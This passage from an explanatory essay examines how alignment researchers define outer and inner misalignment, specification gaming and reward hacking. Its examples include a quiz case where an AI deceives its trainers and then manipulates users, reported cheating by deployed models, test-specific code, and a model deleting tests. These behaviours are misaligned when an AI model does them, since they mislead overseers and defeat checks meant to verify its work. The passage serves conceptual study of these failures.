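The other definitions disagree mainly about the lava case. Hubinger, Shimi and Skalse and colleagues treat the +100 reward for lava as an outer alignment failure even though the robot never received it, because they judge a reward function by what it favours wherever it applies. Shah, Ngo and Byrnes consider the rewards that shaped the robot, none of which was wrong. Their definitions are more useful to developers who want to fix the robot, since correcting the lava reward without adding lava to the training maps would change nothing.

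Hubinger's two definitions and Shimi's agree on all four cases but differ when the loss is the distance from the order. Shimi's definition would pass this loss because one optimal policy spares the pipes. Both of Hubinger's fail it because another optimal policy melts them, and a model whose only objective was to minimize the distance could follow either policy.

### The same failure told twice

The table's columns for the red exits and for the model that is good only in training are identical. In both cases, the reward is right and the model behaves perfectly in training. The models go wrong for different reasons, but this doesn't change any definition's verdict. Many researchers nevertheless treat deception as a special case, as Shah found when he gave a short quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers.

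In Shah's quiz, an AI writes changes to a program, and people reward it when they accept a change. They always judge correctly during training. After deployment, the AI forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. Most of the researchers called this an outer alignment failure. Shah then added that the AI had noticed it was in training and had written useful changes to deceive people. Almost everyone called this version an inner alignment failure. But the second version only adds detail to the first, so a failure that was clearly outer can't become clearly inner.

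Shah speculated that people blame the training process when a story describes that process, and blame the model when a story describes the model's thoughts. Among other explanations, he suggested that people may assume a story contains every relevant detail. One reader said he had simply thought deception was the less likely explanation of the shorter story.

The verdict also depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful changes, the feedback was good in both stories and both failures are inner. If it means rewarding useful changes only when the AI made them for the right reasons, the deceptive AI received bad feedback and its failure is outer. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* makes a related point about kidnapping. People expect a narrow AI to learn not to kidnap anyone even if its reward doesn't mention kidnapping, so they hold the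 training process responsible if it does. They expect a general-purpose AI's reward to cover kidnapping. The essay proposes stating what the reward and the training process are each responsible for before classifying any failure.

Shah proposes using the distinction between outer and inner alignment only for planning, and no longer for classifying failures. Developers would decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, and then look for situations in which the AI would still act badly. Paul Christiano has a similar view. In an interview that Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Christiano doubted that anyone can look at a system and identify an outer part and an inner part. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan in which developers find an objective that captures what people want "well enough to be getting on with", and then build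 a system that has adopted that objective, or at least pursues nothing else.

Christiano's use isn't in the table because it doesn't classify single failures. It also has a gap, which he acknowledged when the interviewer asked, because its two steps involve different kinds of objective. The first objective ranks systems, for example by how good it would be for people to deploy a system that behaves in a certain way, while the second is something a system could pursue. A good objective for ranking systems may not be a good one for any of them to pursue.

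### What people call it now

Researchers still use "outer alignment" in 2025 and 2026, but often without defining it in terms of optimal models, as Hubinger originally did. By November 2025, Hubinger himself was using it for the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. A critic who replied to him understood the term the same way, and argued that people can use today's well-behaved models to monitor more capable ones.

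Other names for these failures have become common. *The technical alignment problem* equates failures of outer alignment with "specification gaming" and failures of inner alignment with "goal misgeneralization". Byrnes had used all four terms for years before he noticed, in spring 2025, that the two pairs matched. He considered dropping one pair but preferred the mental picture that "outer" and "inner" give. He also reported that Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dislikes "misgeneralization" because it suggests the AI has made a mistake by its own standards. A few people say "malgeneralization" instead.

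The newer terms differ somewhat in meaning from the older ones. Specification gaming is behaviour that gets a system a high score in a way nobody intended, whereas outer misalignment is a fault in an objective, which may be there before anyone trains a system on it. A reward of +100 for lava is faulty even if no robot ever collects it. Specification gaming is the easier term to apply, because people can recognise it without knowing what an optimal policy would do. But an objective may be unsafe to optimise further even if nobody has observed any gaming.

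The term "reward hacking" has caused a similar dispute. In spring 2025, many people used it for lying and cheating by OpenAI's o3 in ordinary use. Byrnes objected that a deployed model receives no reward, so it cannot be hacking one. According to replies in the same thread, Anthropic blamed reward hacking during training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to write code for particular tests, a use that fits Byrnes's narrower meaning. Other replies noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had also applied the term to behaviour in evaluations, for instance when OpenAI's o1-preview solved a security challenge in an unintended way.

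One reader, Rauno Arike, suggested keeping "reward hacking" for reinforcement learning and using "specification gaming" whenever a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose, including instructions in a prompt. Byrnes replied with an example in which a user asks a model to debug some code without cheating, and the model deletes the tests. He argued that this isn't specification gaming, because the model broke its instructions. Arike agreed, but said he would call deleting the tests specification gaming if the user had asked the model to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass. If that request also said not to cheat, he would consider the case borderline, because it depends on what "don't cheat" implicitly rules out.
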